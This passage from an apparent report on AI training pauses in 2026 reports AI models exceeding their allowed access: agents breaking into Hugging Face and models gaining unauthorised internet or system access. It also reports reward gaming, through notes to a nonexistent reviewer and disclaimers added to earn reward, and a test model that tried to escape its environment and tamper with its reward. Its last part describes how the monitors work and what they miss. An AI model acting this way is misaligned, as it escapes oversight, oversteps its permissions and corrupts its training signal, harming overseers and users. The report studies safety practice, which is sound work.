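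But keeping guidelines stable also preserves their mistakes. OpenAI's labellers in 2019 followed instructions that penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and the copying would have continued under the same instructions. A team that has to change its guidelines does best to change them between rounds and have people rejudge a sample of old pairs under the new version. The share of judgements that change shows how far the team can still trust the old data.

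### Unplanned stops in 2026

In the time model, training stops when the team plans a stop. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training for other reasons, mainly security.

During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training after this incident, while engineers improved the isolation of the training systems and extended monitoring. A large reinforcement learning run was paused for longer, until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

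Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Teams of agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments so that engineers could find and repair the weak points, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The two pauses total 25 days, roughly a third of the time between the July incident and 1 October, though they did not cover exactly the same training.

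Anthropic reported similar delays in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment here is a set of tasks with the program that scores them. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitoring program.

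Unplanned stops have lasted from 11 days to several weeks. Eleven days is 264 hours, about as long as five generations of REvolve's driving task or 53 of Cursor's cycles. Both companies spent part of that time building safeguards, so a team that already had them might restart sooner.

Anthropic later announced a planned delay. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay runs from November to January and followed no specific incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic may extend it if safety work is not far enough along by then. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in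 research to make later models more capable. People can schedule other work around a planned delay, whereas an emergency pause interrupts them.

Both companies report work on rewards, but neither describes a pause in which people judged the policy's behaviour and engineers used those judgements to revise its reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions improving reward models to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. *Path to Astra* adds that grading during reinforcement learning has become more careful and consistent. Neither document gives details or connects these changes to human comparisons.

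Anthropic describes a case closer to a review round. In February 2026, it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model also kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Engineers discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits.

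In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It does not say that training stopped. During the freeze, it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and put them back only after repairs. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification. People reviewed the rewards for faults in the scoring but did not rank the policy's replies.

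Anthropic also found that the reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. To see what such faults can do, the company trained a model on 80 environments with exploitable rewards. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its restricted environment and was willing to tamper with its own reward function.

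The February rollback also raises the question of how often a team should stop to look. Suppose a check halts training for c hours, faults appear every M hours on average, and the team checks every I hours. If each check catches any fault, the team discards half an interval of training per fault on average. The share of time lost is roughly

c / I + I / (2M),

which is lowest when I is the square root of 2 × c × M. With four-hour checks and one fault every 30 days, the best interval is about 76 hours and the loss is about 11 per cent. Daily checks would lose 18 per cent and weekly checks 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the formula counts only wasted training. If the policy is already serving users, a fault harms them for as long as it goes unnoticed, and the team should check more often.

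Automatic monitoring can shorten the wait without halting training. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity being monitored. The system looks for actions such as unauthorised access and data theft. It would probably miss a chatbot that was slowly learning to flatter its users, because flattery breaks no security rule.
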